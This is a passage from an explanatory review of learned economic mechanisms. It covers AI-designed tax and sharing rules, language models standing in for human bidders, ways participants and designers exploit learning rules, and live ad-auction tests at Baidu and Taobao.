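eᵢ = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ/C, with w = (R/200)²²

R is the size of the pool, cᵢ is what the player returned in the last round, and C is the total that all players returned. The exponent of 22 makes each player's share almost purely proportional to what they returned, unless the pool is nearly full. A player who returned nothing receives 50 units from a full pool, but only 15 from a pool of 190 and 4 from a pool of 180. A player who has been shut out can therefore rejoin, but only when the pool is nearly full.

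In a second experiment, people kept about as much under this formula as under the learned rule, and inequality was lower under the formula. The researchers then retrained the designer with data from 453 more groups and tested the new learned rule and the formula on 80 groups each. People kept slightly more under the new rule, but inequality was again lower under the formula. Players rated the formula as fairer and easier to understand, and were more eager to play under it again. They may have preferred it partly because the researchers explained how the hand-written rules worked, which they couldn't do for a neural network.

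The researchers could write the simple formula only because they had studied the learned rule. The search was most useful here as a source of ideas for a rule that people could read. Simulations with the imitation players had also predicted that the formula would do about as well as the learned rule, although none of the players' training data came from games that used the formula.

### Do short games show how people adapt?

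A game of 10 or 40 rounds gives people little time to find weaknesses in a rule. A learned rule may also work at first only because it is unfamiliar. To address these concerns, Koster and colleagues ran a fourth common-pool experiment, in which 80 groups of four played three games in a row. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round, so nobody could plan for the last round.

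People kept more under the retrained rule than under the proportional rule in all three games. Between the first and third games, their earnings rose under the retrained rule and fell under the proportional one. This is good evidence that the benefit doesn't come from players' inexperience. But the three games together averaged only about 80 rounds, all in one session. Taxpayers and sellers have years to adapt, and they can hire advisers and learn tricks from other people. None of these experiments tested that kind of adaptation.

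### Language models in place of human bidders

Experiments with people are expensive, so a designer might prefer to train or test rules with language models that stand in for them. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; updated September 2026) compares five models with human bidders in earlier laboratory experiments. The models received the rules, a value for the item and an instruction to maximise expected profit.

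The comparison includes ascending-clock auctions, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains. This is strategically like a second-price auction, but people make fewer mistakes because at each price they only have to decide whether to stay in. In the open version, bidders can see rivals drop out, and in the closed version they can't. The table shows how far the average bid was from the bid that theory recommends, as a percentage of the average recommended bid:

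| Auction | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama-3-8B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, independent values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 24.1 | 38.2 | 0.1 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 53.1 | 1.4 |
| Closed clock, related values | 5.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | too few bids | too few bids | no bids |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 54.9 | 0.2 |
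| Open clock, related values | 3.5 | 0.8 | too few bids | 5.7 | too few bids | no bids |

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as people do. Where there were enough bids, they also did better in clock auctions than in sealed-bid ones. When five auctions were compared in pairs, GPT-4o's errors ranked them in the same order as people's errors in eight of the ten pairs.

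The models' errors often differed from people's in both size and direction. In second-price auctions with independent values, 67 per cent of human bids were above the bidder's value and only 6 per cent were below it. When GPT-4o's bid differed from its value by more than 2 per cent, it was too low 81 per cent of the time. Gemini always bid too low in such cases, and Claude was the only model that mostly bid too high, as people did.

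The human figures are estimates. Earlier studies rarely published individual bids, so Shah and colleagues reconstructed them from summary statistics, such as the share of people who bid too high. The team therefore relies on the human data only for rankings and directions.

A more capable model was not a better substitute for people. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly as theory recommends in the sealed-bid auctions in the table, so its bids could not be used to predict which formats people would find difficult. Llama-3-8B, a small model, made large errors and did worse in second-price auctions than in first-price ones. All five models did reproduce one human pattern. When an item is worth the same to everyone but bidders have only rough estimates of its value, the winner tends to be someone who overestimated it. As a result, both people and the models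 made larger errors in first-price auctions than in second-price ones.

Shah and colleagues then tested whether the models could predict the effect of a change in wording. People bid more truthfully in a sealed second-price auction when the instructions describe the bid as the price at which they would drop out as the price on a clock rises. This description cut GPT-4o's average error from 11.8 to 6.2 per cent and Claude's from 8.1 to 7.1, but raised Gemini's from 5.0 to 9.3. Shah and colleagues' explanation is that Gemini already bid nearly truthfully, which would explain a lack of improvement but not an error that nearly doubled.

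In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) again found that models bid too low in second-price auctions and that a clock format reduced their errors. Three of the four models were also used in the earlier study, so the evidence is only partly independent. They also report that more capable models bid close to truthfully. The models that most resemble people date from 2024 and early 2025, so a designer who switches to the newest model may predict human mistakes less accurately.

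Shah and colleagues recommend using several models to screen possible auctions, then testing the most promising ones on people. They advise first checking that the models reproduce known human rankings. Their GPT-4o experiments cost less than $400, compared with roughly $15,000 for a similar human study.

This screening is less useful to a designer that searches for the highest revenue, because the models preserve the ranking of auctions by difficulty but not necessarily by revenue. In a second-price auction, people's high bids push revenue above the theoretical level, while most models' low bids push it below. A designer trained on those models could reject a second-price auction that would have earned more from people than the format it chose.

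## What new exploits do learned rules open, and for whom?

People in the experiments above had one session to find weaknesses in a rule. The AI Economist's simulated workers trained for a billion steps, and the high earners among them found a way to pay less tax.

### Earning nothing one year and double the next

The simulated tax applies to each year separately, and high-income workers learned to shift work between years so that more of their income fell into low-rate brackets. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming, as distinct from tax evasion, which the simulation rules out.

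Suppose a worker earns 100 coins over two years. One schedule takes 40 per cent of the first 50 coins in each year and 10 per cent of the rest. The other has the same rates in reverse. The table shows the total tax:

| Schedule | Earns 50 in each year | Earns 0, then 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% up to 50 coins, 10% above | 40 | 25 |
| 10% up to 50 coins, 40% above | 10 | 25 |

Earning everything in one year cuts the total tax by 15 coins if rates fall as income rises, and adds 15 if they rise with it. If rates never fall as income rises, moving income from a lean year to a good one can't reduce the total tax, which explains why Zheng and colleagues saw no gaming under the progressive US schedule. Under their learned schedule, whose rates dropped at 160 coins, a worker who earned 160 coins in each of two years could cut their total tax by moving some income from one year to the other.

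In 2020, Zheng and colleagues wrote that the learned schedule performs well despite this behaviour. This description is fair, because the workers were already gaming the tax when the researchers measured welfare. The 2022 paper adds that the learned tax lost more revenue as gaming increased but still raised the most overall. Neither result shows how much better a tax without this weakness would have done. One such tax would be based on average income over two years. Under the first schedule, the worker described earlier would then owe 40 coins, however the income was spread. The designer couldn't find this remedy because it could only set seven rates on annual income.

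The simulation may also be wrong about who gains. Its workers can work twice as hard one year and rest the next without being worse off, because each unit of labour lowers their utility by the same amount. Few employees could do that, but a business owner may be able to delay receiving a payment by a month without working any differently. Outside the simulation, the savings would probably go to people who control when their income arrives.

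### Teaching the seller to charge less

Participants can also change the rules if the designer learns from what they do. Suppose a seller offers a buyer one item in each of two rounds, and the buyer values each at 10. The seller first asks for 6, then raises the price to 9 if the buyer accepts or lowers it to 3 if the buyer refuses.

| Buyer's choices | Buyer's gain | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|
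| Accept 6, then accept 9 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 15 |
| Refuse 6, then accept 3 | 0 + 7 = 7 | 3 |

The buyer does better by refusing a price it would otherwise have accepted. If the seller had kept the price at 6, the buyer would have accepted twice, and revenue would have been 12.

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies this problem over many rounds. Its example is online advertising, where many auctions have only one bidder and the minimum price alone determines revenue. A standard no-regret pricing algorithm doesn't protect the seller, because it guarantees only about as much revenue as the best fixed price in hindsight. If the buyer accepts only very low prices, that best price is very low, so the algorithm can meet its guarantee while earning almost nothing.

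Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would earn from an honest buyer. The shortfall depends on the buyer's patience. In the example, if the buyer gives gains in the second round a weight of γ, refusing pays only if 7γ is more than 4 + γ, so γ must be above two thirds. Over T rounds with weights γ₁ to γ_T, patience is the sum of the weights:

T_γ = γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_T

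If values lie between 0 and 1, then for every pricing algorithm there is a buyer who causes a shortfall of at least T_γ/12, where T_γ is the sum of the weights the buyer gives to the rounds. A fully patient buyer gives every round a weight of 1, so the seller can lose an average of at least 1/12 per round, however long it learns.

Sellers can do well against impatient buyers. One of the paper's algorithms starts at the highest price, lowers it slightly after each refusal and never raises it. Suppose it makes a million offers to a buyer who values each item at 0.5 and gives each round 10 per cent less weight than the one before. The paper's bound then limits the seller's shortfall to about 20,700, or 4 per cent of the items' total value of 500,000. But if the weight falls by only 0.1 per cent per round, the bound exceeds that total value, so it guarantees the seller nothing. An advertiser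 who bids thousands of times a day could easily be that patient.

Another algorithm tests each price for many rounds before choosing one, so a buyer gives up more by lying. If the seller in the example asked for 6 in the first three rounds and changed the price only in the fourth, an honest buyer would gain 13 and one who refused all three offers would gain 7.

### Bids that lower the minimum price

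Sellers often set a separate minimum price for each bidder, based on that bidder's past bids. *Learning to bid in revenue-maximizing auctions* (Nedelec, El Karoui and Perchet, 2019) shows how a bidder can exploit this. A simple case with one bidder, whose value for the item is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, illustrates the method. If the bidder bids honestly, the seller sets the minimum at 0.5 and sells half the time. On average, the seller earns 0.25 and the bidder gains 0.125.

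Suppose the bidder instead bids 0.25/(1 − v) whenever v is below 0.5, and honestly otherwise. Every bid is then at least 0.25. For any minimum r between 0.25 and 0.5, the chance that a bid reaches it is 0.25/r, so the seller earns 0.25 on average. A tiny change in the bids would make the lowest of these minimums the most profitable. The seller then lowers the minimum to 0.25, and the bidder wins every time and gains 0.25 on average, twice as much as before. Nedelec and colleagues describe this as "Lose small to win big": the bidder sometimes pays 0.25 for an item worth only 0.1 to it, but these losses keep the price low in every other auction.

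This bidder doubles its gain without costing the seller anything, because the seller makes more sales at a lower price. Nedelec and colleagues also trained a neural network to find more profitable bidding strategies against honest rivals. In a second-price auction with a separate minimum price for each bidder, the network's bidder gained 50 per cent more than an honest one when it had one rival and 14 per cent more when it had three. In Myerson's auction, which earns the seller the most when the data are honest, the increases were 113 and 67 per cent respectively. Myerson's auction was easier to exploit because it uses the estimated distribution of values to choose the winner as well as the minimum price, so false data can distort more of the outcome.

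Both auctions are strategyproof once their rules are fixed, but bidders may still gain by lying if their bids determine future rules. Misreport regret doesn't capture this incentive because it measures only the gain from lying within a single auction. If a company regularly retrained RegretNet on its customers' bids, the network could have almost no misreport regret after every update, and bidders could still benefit from lying to influence later updates.

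The large gains come from a favourable case in which only one bidder is strategic and the seller adjusts its rules exactly to that bidder's data. *Thresholding at the monopoly price* (2018) also considers an equilibrium between strategic bidders. Those bidders gain as much as they would in a second-price auction with no minimum price, so they lose nothing when the seller tries to learn from their bids.

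A similar problem arises when a regulator learns how large an incentive each person needs to choose a sustainable option. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) studies people who imitate somebody with a different profile to influence the offers they receive. Imitators must sometimes make choices they otherwise wouldn't. As with the impatient buyer, they benefit only if later offers improve enough to make up for this.

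### Free samples for a learning buyer

A designer can exploit learning participants too. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller facing one buyer who uses a mean-based learning algorithm. Such an algorithm adds up what each action would have earned so far and almost never picks one whose total is clearly below the highest. Many common no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights.

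In their example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of all rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the rest. The buyer keeps separate totals for each value. Over 1,200 rounds, the best fixed price would earn the seller 300. Suppose the seller instead gives the item away for 600 rounds to anyone who bids 1, then charges 1 for the same bid.

When the item is worth 1/4, the buyer builds up a surplus during the free rounds, uses it up over the first 200 expensive rounds and then stops buying. When the item is worth 1/2, the surplus lasts until the end, so the buyer keeps paying twice what the item is worth. The seller earns 200 from the first 200 expensive rounds, when the buyer always buys, and another 200 from the last 400, when the buyer buys half the time, for a total of 400. The buyer still satisfies the no-regret condition. With a value of 1/2, for example, its total gain is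 zero, the same as if it had never bought anything.

Braverman and colleagues prove that a more elaborate version can earn nearly the item's full average value, about 600 here, from any mean-based buyer. The same auction works for every distribution of values, but it depends on luring the buyer into bidding above its value. If the buyer never does, the seller can still beat the best fixed price by starting with a high minimum price and gradually lowering it. A simple version of this earns 350 in the example.

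Buyers can protect themselves with a better algorithm. In the example, a buyer with a value of 1/2 would have done better to copy its behaviour at a value of 1/4 and stop buying after round 800. Braverman and colleagues construct a no-regret algorithm that also checks whether the buyer would have done better by copying its behaviour at another value. They prove that a seller can earn essentially no more from a buyer using this algorithm than by charging the best fixed price. This also holds for several buyers if they all use the algorithm. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) also looks for no-regret bidding algorithms that an auctioneer can't exploit.

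### Which learners can a designer exploit?

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extend the question to any repeated game between a designer and one learner. Let V be the designer's payoff per round in the Stackelberg equilibrium. Against any no-regret learner, the designer can guarantee a total of at least:

(V − ε)T − o(T)

Here ε can be as small as the designer likes, and o(T) is a loss that becomes negligible per round as T grows. The proof requires that no action of the learner's is made redundant by its other actions. Deng and colleagues also prove that the designer can't earn noticeably more than V per round if any one of these conditions holds:

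- The two players' payoffs always add up to the same number, so one can gain only at the other's expense.
- The learner has only two actions.
- The learner has no swap regret, meaning that it couldn't have gained noticeably by replacing one of its actions with another every time it used it.

Outside these cases, some games let a designer earn more than V from a mean-based learner. The next table is a version of Deng and colleagues' example, with the designer's payoff first:

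| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Designer plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

No fixed strategy earns the designer more than 0 per round, but the designer can do better by playing Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first half, the learner's totals are 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right, so it has been playing Left. Once the designer switches, Left falls behind Right within a few rounds. Middle is now the best response, but its total starts at −500 and only reaches 0 in the final round. The learner therefore plays Right for almost all of the second half, and the designer earns about 990. A learner with no swap regret would not have kept playing Right, because Middle would have paid 1 more in nearly every round in which it did so.

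Finding the best strategy of this kind can be difficult. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves a hardness result for mean-based learners. This gives participants only limited protection, since giving something away and then raising the price is easy to think of. A designer trained by RL to maximise revenue could also find such a strategy, without anyone intending it, if it is allowed to change prices over time and its simulated buyers use mean-based algorithms.

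### Lying to one's own bidding agent

Advertisers often tell a software agent what a click is worth to them and let it bid. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, show that an advertiser can do better by misreporting that value to its own agent, even in a second-price auction.

In one simulation, two multiplicative-weights agents bid for users who reported values of 1 and 0.5. The agent with the higher reported value won almost every auction but paid only about 0.27 on average. The other agent earned nothing from any losing bid, so it had no reason to settle on 0.5 and often bid less. If the user who reported 1 had a true value of 0.4, an honest report would lose every auction, but reporting 1 would win almost all of them at about 0.27 each, for an average gain of about 0.13.

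Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based agents in a first-price auction settle into a stable pattern of bids, the one with the higher reported value wins and pays about the other's reported value. For the users, this works like a second-price auction, so they have nothing to gain by misreporting their values to their agents. The result doesn't cover all learning bidders. Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners, for example, settled on much lower bids in first-price auctions.

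Sellers can lose a great deal of revenue when users misreport their values. Kolumbus and Nisan also studied a first-price auction for two advertising slots, in which both users had a value of 1. In the equilibrium between the users, one exaggerates their value as much as possible and the other reports a value somewhat below 1. The seller then receives 11 per cent of the total value, compared with 31 per cent when both users report honestly.

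Misreporting can also leave all the users worse off. In a companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, consider two firms whose agents decide how much to produce. If one firm tells its agent that production costs are lower than they really are, the agent produces more, and the rival's agent learns to cut back. The table gives profits, scaled so that honest firms earn 100 each:

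| Reports to the agents | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 100 | 100 |
| First firm understates its cost by a quarter | 112.5 | 56 |
| Both understate their costs by a fifth | 72 | 72 |

The last row is the equilibrium between the firms. Customers benefit, because the price is 10 per cent lower than under honest reports.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove a more general result for two-player games in which one player has an action that is always best. If that player could do better by committing to a strategy first, and players can misreport enough of their payoffs, it gains by misinforming its agent. The false report works like a commitment because the agent will act on it whatever the other player does.

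*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) proposes adding randomness to second-price auctions to solve this problem. For example, if the seller occasionally offered the item to one bidder at a random price, even an agent that usually loses would learn that it earns the most by bidding the value reported to it. Reporting honestly to the agents then becomes optimal again. The drawback is that the seller sometimes sells to the bidder with the lower value.

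### Searching for loopholes in legal procedure

Software can also look for exploits in rules that people wrote. In *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025), agents played plaintiff and defendant in a simplified lawsuit. They could choose from 13 actions, such as requesting documents, filing a motion or offering to settle, and a simulated judge could grant motions or impose sanctions. Some agents found sequences of permitted steps that drove up the other side's costs or used delay to pressure it.

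The results don't show that learning made this abuse worse. Badhe scored agents on how much procedural pressure they put on their opponents. A simple hand-written strategy scored about 24, a language model about 11, and the two strategies that had learned from practice about 1. An agent trained by reinforcement learning won the most cases overall, but it had trained only against the hand-written strategy. In a tournament between all four, it had an advantage only over that strategy.

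It is also unclear whether tougher judges would help. Badhe writes that stricter sanctions reliably reduced exploitation, but the paper's figures show an average score of 24.6 when sanctions were least likely and 25.7 when they were most likely, a difference well within the margin of error. Badhe did not compare the simulation with real court cases, so it is better evidence that researchers can search legal rules for exploits automatically than of how common such exploits would be.

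### Which defences help?

Keeping the rules fixed removes the reward for false data. If the seller in the two-round example always charged 6, the buyer would have no reason to refuse. Amin and colleagues show that a seller facing a fully patient buyer loses nothing by keeping its rule fixed, because learning from such a buyer earns no more than repeating a good one-round rule. Fixed rules also protect no-regret learners, who eventually settle on a best response to them.

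The designer has to commit to the rules themselves, not just to the algorithm that learns them. Amin and colleagues' seller announces its learning algorithm in advance, which lets the buyer manipulate it. Even when the rules are fixed, the designer can exploit the agents. Braverman and colleagues' seller can set every price before the first round and still exploit a mean-based buyer, which looks only at the past. Fixed rules also can't adapt when the economy changes, and they don't prevent tax gaming, since a permanent schedule with falling rates would give high earners permanent savings. A reasonable compromise is to revise the rules rarely and after long periods of observation, so that false behaviour is expensive to keep up.

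Another defence is to limit how much one participant's data counts. Suppose the seller faces 100 identical buyers and sets the second price at 3 plus 6 times the share of buyers who accepted the first. One buyer who refuses lowers the next price from 9 to 8.94, which saves that buyer 0.06 but costs them 4. But if everyone refuses, the price still falls to 3, so a group that can coordinate has as much to gain as the single buyer had. A seller could also set each buyer's price using only other buyers' data, but that works poorly if buyers differ widely or there are few of them. Nedelec and colleagues cite a median of six participants in online advertising auctions.

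Adversarial testing before the rules are used can find exploits that nobody thought of, if the test makes them possible. A test for tax gaming has to reward the participant over several years, because the trick doesn't show up within a single year. A test for false data has to let the designer keep learning, because a dishonest participant is trying to change the rules, and frozen rules can't change. An auditor could check whether the designer exploits its participants by running the same rules against a mean-based learner and one with no swap regret, and seeing whether the mean-based learner ends up much worse off.

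Even a good test may miss an exploit, as the regret checks on RegretFormer's auctions did. Nedelec and colleagues instead use their results to argue for simpler, more transparent auctions, which give both bidders and sellers less to exploit. Their experiments support this for bidders, since the simplest of the auctions with personal minimum prices gave the strategic bidder the smallest advantage when there were three or more bidders.

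## What happened when learned rules were used in real markets?

Large advertising platforms have run auctions with learned rules since at least 2018, and several have published the results of live tests. Most of these systems learn from records of past bids and clicks and treat the bids as fixed, so an outer loop searches for better rules but there is no inner loop in which advertisers adapt. A successful test therefore shows that a learned rule worked with real advertisers, but it usually provides little evidence about two-level learning.

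### Minimum prices at Baidu

The main exception comes from Baidu, China's largest search engine, which auctions advertising slots on its results pages. Shen, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Mechanism Design*, tried to learn a minimum price for each major bidder on each keyword. They first trained a neural network to predict an advertiser's next-day bids from four days of its bids, clicks and payments. The data covered eight months and 400 keywords, which brought in about 10 per cent of Baidu's revenue. Baidu already varied its minimum prices at random, so the data showed how advertisers responded to different minimums.

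A search program then used this model to look ahead and decide whether to cut each minimum price by 5 per cent, keep it, or raise it by 5 per cent. Over 120 simulated days, the resulting minimum prices earned more than Baidu's existing ones and the best fixed ones. A much simpler rule, which changed one bidder's minimum at a time in whichever direction seemed to raise revenue, did only slightly worse. These results came from a simulation built on real data, not from live auctions.

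Baidu had earlier run a live experiment with fixed minimums. For each bidder and keyword, it chose the minimum that would earn the most if bids stayed the same. This is the same mistake as assuming, in the labour-tax example, that people will work as much after a tax rise. Revenue was high at first, fell back after about 10 to 20 days, and settled at about 10 per cent above its original level. The simulation reproduced this pattern, which is some evidence that the model captured how advertisers adapt. Shen and colleagues don't report how many auctions the experiment covered.

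They also write that Baidu adopted a "mild version" of their system, and cite its first-quarter 2018 financial report as evidence that revenue rose. But total revenue doesn't show the effect of one pricing change. Advertisers can also influence the minimum prices that a platform learns from their bids. *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (2020) studies this problem.

### Learned rankings on Taobao

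More detailed live results come from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. The usual baseline there is the generalised second-price auction (GSP), which ranks ads by bid times predicted click rate. For each click, an advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position. In *Optimizing Multiple Performance Metrics with Deep GSP Auctions for E-commerce Advertising*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced Deep GSP, which replaces the multiplication with a neural network that can also take into account the product, the user and the advertiser's budget.

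In their paper's example, three ads compete for two slots. The advertisers bid 10, 2.4 and 1.3 per click, and users click on the ads 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time, respectively. GSP shows the first two ads and earns 0.87 per user from 0.3 clicks. A formula that gives more weight to the click rate shows the first and third ads and earns 1.33 per user from 0.4 clicks.

Part of the gain in this example comes from a shortcut that Deep GSP uses to calculate prices quickly. The shortcut charges the first advertiser 9.54 per click, although a bid of about 8.89 would have kept the top position under the same formula. The advertiser could save money by bidding 9 instead of 10. With exact prices, revenue would be about 1.24. The shortcut mattered less on Taobao's data, where average prices were within about 1 per cent of the exact ones.

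The live test ran on a single day, 1 August 2020, with 1 per cent of traffic. When Deep GSP optimised only for revenue, revenue per ad view rose by 5.2 per cent, but sales per ad view fell by 2.0 per cent. Advertisers' sales per unit of spending therefore fell by about 7 per cent. An objective that also counted clicks, purchases and sales improved all of these measures but raised revenue by only 1.8 per cent.

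Zhang and colleagues also added a penalty to limit how much advertisers lose when the platform changes its objective. In offline tests of one such change, a 10 per cent limit reduced the platform's score to 79 per cent of what it could reach without a limit. Learning on live traffic is risky for the platform too, so *Optimizing Sponsored Search Ranking Strategy by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) starts training on simulated data.

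Taobao's next system, the Deep Neural Auction (DNA), also takes competing ads into account and can calculate prices without the shortcut. *Neural Auction* (2021) describes a two-week test on 1 per cent of traffic, or about a billion auctions. With revenue held level, DNA raised clicks by 12 per cent in one setting and sales by 16 per cent in another, compared with a version of GSP that balances several goals. In a second test, which lasted nearly two months, DNA raised revenue by 5.7 per cent and sales by 14.5 per cent compared with ordinary GSP. Taobao later deployed the system fully.

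### Arranging whole lists of ads

DNA scores each ad before the ads next to it are chosen, but two similar ads side by side may take clicks from each other. *Contextual Generative Auction with Permutation-level Externalities for Online Advertising* (2024) describes CGA, a system that builds the whole list. One network picks the ads in order, a second predicts how each ad's clicks depend on its neighbours, and a third sets the payments, using a penalty on misreport regret like RegretNet's. Taobao tested CGA against DNA from 19 to 25 August 2023.

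*Deterministic-Allocation and Anonymous Joint Advertising in E-commerce Platforms* (2025) applies a similar penalty to ads that a brand and a store pay for together. An unnamed e-commerce platform tested the paper's system, JTransNet, for a month and then adopted it fully. *NGA* (2025) also reports higher revenue in live tests of a system that accounts for how ads and ordinary content affect each other.

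| System | Compared with | Length | Share of traffic | Revenue | Click rate | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep GSP, revenue only | GSP | 1 day | 1% | +5.2% | +3.1% | −2.0% |
| Deep GSP, all goals | GSP | 1 day | 1% | +1.8% | +6.2% | +3.7% |
| DNA | GSP | nearly 2 months | not stated | +5.7% | +18.9% | +14.5% |
| CGA | DNA | 7 days | 2% | +3.2% | +1.4% | +6.4% |
| JTransNet | Platform's previous joint auction | 1 month | 40% | +1.9% | not reported | not reported |

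In CGA's test, advertisers' return on investment also rose by 3.5 per cent. CGA's developers take this as a sign that the extra revenue came from better placement, not higher prices. This explanation fits the rise in sales, at least for that week.

It is harder to establish how much advertisers could gain by lying, because that depends on what they want. *Neural Auction* assumes that they want the best position they can get without exceeding a maximum price. It finds that lying could cut their payments under DNA by only about 0.04 per cent when the auction maximises revenue. CGA's developers assume that advertisers want profit, and estimate from artificial bids that lying would raise it by 8 to 10 per cent under DNA and by 2 to 4 per cent under CGA.

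The JTransNet paper accepts a small gain from lying because finding the best lie takes advertisers time and money. This is reasonable for a small shop that sets its bids by hand, but less so for an advertiser whose software can try thousands of bids a day.

### A feed auction that rules out lying

*MIRT* (Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues, October 2026) proposed an exactly strategyproof auction for a whole feed of ads and ordinary posts. Several of the researchers work at Meta, but the team tested the auction only on synthetic data.

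An advertiser can gain by lying about how much it values clicks when a network arranges the feed freely. For example, an ad for outdoor equipment may get many clicks just below a friend's post about hiking. If the advertiser bids more, the network may move the ad higher, away from that post, where it gets fewer clicks. The advertiser would then do better to bid below its true value.

MIRT's network proposes a set of feeds without seeing any bids. The auction then uses the bids to add up the value of each feed and picks the one with the highest total. Each advertiser pays for the value that others lose because of its bid.

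For example, suppose the network proposes two feeds. Feed A brings the equipment seller 10 clicks and is worth 50 to everyone else. Feed B brings the seller 4 clicks and is worth 70 to everyone else. Without the seller's bid, the auction would choose B, so the seller pays 20 if the auction chooses A and nothing if it chooses B. A seller who values a click at 5 gains 30 from A and 20 from B. A seller who values a click at 3 gains 10 from A and 12 from B. In both cases, an honest bid leads the auction to choose the feed the seller prefers.

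The difficult part is choosing which feeds to propose. In the main test, the feed had 24 places, to be filled with 18 posts and 6 ads chosen from 10, which allows about 10²⁶ arrangements. The network therefore learned, through reinforcement learning, to propose a varied set of feeds that was likely to include a good one whatever the bids were. With 256 proposals, total value was about 5 per cent higher than under a modified version of CGA, but revenue was about 15 per cent lower.

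CGA's revenue figure in this comparison assumes honest bids. Elahi and colleagues found that advertisers could raise their gains by more than 10 per cent by bidding dishonestly in their versions of CGA and NGA. Their figure is higher than the one CGA's developers report, but they changed the auction to include ordinary posts, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable. MIRT's guarantee also assumes that advertisers want to maximise profit, but many want the highest return on investment.

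Two other recent designs charge winners their own bids. *One Model, Two Markets* (2026), which uses a single model to generate both ads and ordinary recommendations, leaves truthful payments to future work. *LLM-Auction* (2025), which places ads in a language model's answers, argues that advertisers will still bid truthfully under its model of bidders. It compares auctions in a single-round simulation with fixed bids, which it describes as standard practice in research on learned auctions. Neither paper shows what revenue would be after advertisers adjusted their bids.

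### What a split test can show

In a split test, the platform randomly sends some traffic to the new auction and the rest to the old one, so both run in the same season and economy. With millions of auctions, even a one-day test can accurately measure the immediate effect of new rules if bids don't change.

Zhang and colleagues argue that their one-day results are stable because the platform handles millions of requests a day. A large sample reduces random error, but it doesn't give advertisers time to react. In Baidu's experiment, revenue fell back only after 10 to 20 days, so a test of one day or one week could have ended while revenue was still unusually high.

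Even a long test can miss how advertisers react if it covers little traffic. If a new auction charges 10 per cent more per click on 1 per cent of traffic, an advertiser's average cost rises by only 0.1 per cent, so the advertiser has almost no reason to change its bids. When the platform adopts the auction everywhere, the cost rises by 10 per cent and the advertiser may respond very differently.

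A larger test gives advertisers more reason to change their bids, but the same advertisers usually bid on both sides of the split, so comparing the two sides can miss the effect of that change. JTransNet's test covered 40 per cent of traffic. If advertisers had responded by cutting all their bids by 3 per cent, revenue would have fallen by roughly 3 per cent on both sides. The test would still have shown a gain of 1.9 per cent, even though revenue under the new auction would have been about 1 per cent lower than before the test.

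Budgets can distort the comparison too. Suppose an advertiser always spends its full budget of 100 a day, and the platform splits traffic equally. If the new auction charges 20 per cent more per click, the advertiser spends about 55 under the new auction and 45 under the old one. The test shows a 20 per cent rise in revenue, but the advertiser still spends 100 in total, so the platform would gain nothing by using the new auction for all its traffic. Small tests have the same problem, because the extra spending under the new auction comes from the same budget.

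To avoid this, a platform could give each advertiser a separate budget and copy of its bidding software for each side. It could also assign whole keywords to one auction or the other, though advertisers might then move their spending between keywords. The published reports of the tests don't mention either precaution.

Bidding software makes adaptation to new rules more likely, but the software may need time to learn. Rawat describes a 2018 system at Alibaba that used RL to adjust bidding every hour for a thousand advertisers, in a market with about 100 million auctions a day. The system trained in a simulator that replayed past auctions, so if the rules changed, it would need records of auctions under the new rules before it could adapt fully.

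A platform can instead switch all its traffic and compare revenue before and after. Several advertising exchanges did this when they moved from second-price to first-price auctions, and some reported large losses. Bichler and colleagues note that bidders took time to adapt and that exchanges struggled to isolate the effect of the switch. Advertising budgets change with the season and the economy, and exchanges switched at different times, which may have shifted demand between them.

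### Who reports the results

The platforms employed or funded the researchers who published these results. Alibaba supported the work on DNA and CGA, and the food-delivery company Meituan helped fund JTransNet. The papers give percentage changes without margins of error or the underlying revenue, so outsiders can't check the figures. The papers also don't show whether small advertisers lost while large ones gained.

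Platforms have a reason to drop an auction that loses money, so full adoption is some evidence that DNA and JTransNet worked. But full adoption also ends the comparison with the old auction. The JTransNet paper says that the system "continues to generate high advertising revenue", which doesn't show how much the old auction would have earned over the same period.

### Governments and central banks

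None of the tax, pension or interest-rate studies described earlier reports that a public body adopted its learned rules. Zheng and colleagues advise caution because their simulation leaves out some choices and costs, and Mi and colleagues because there is little public data on how people respond to policy. Koster and colleagues think elected representatives should decide which policies to adopt.

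Governments also can't experiment as easily as advertising platforms can. Deep GSP updated its ranking every 15 minutes, and Taobao could return to an earlier version of DNA if something went wrong. A tax change usually requires legislation, and people may take years to adjust how much they work and save.
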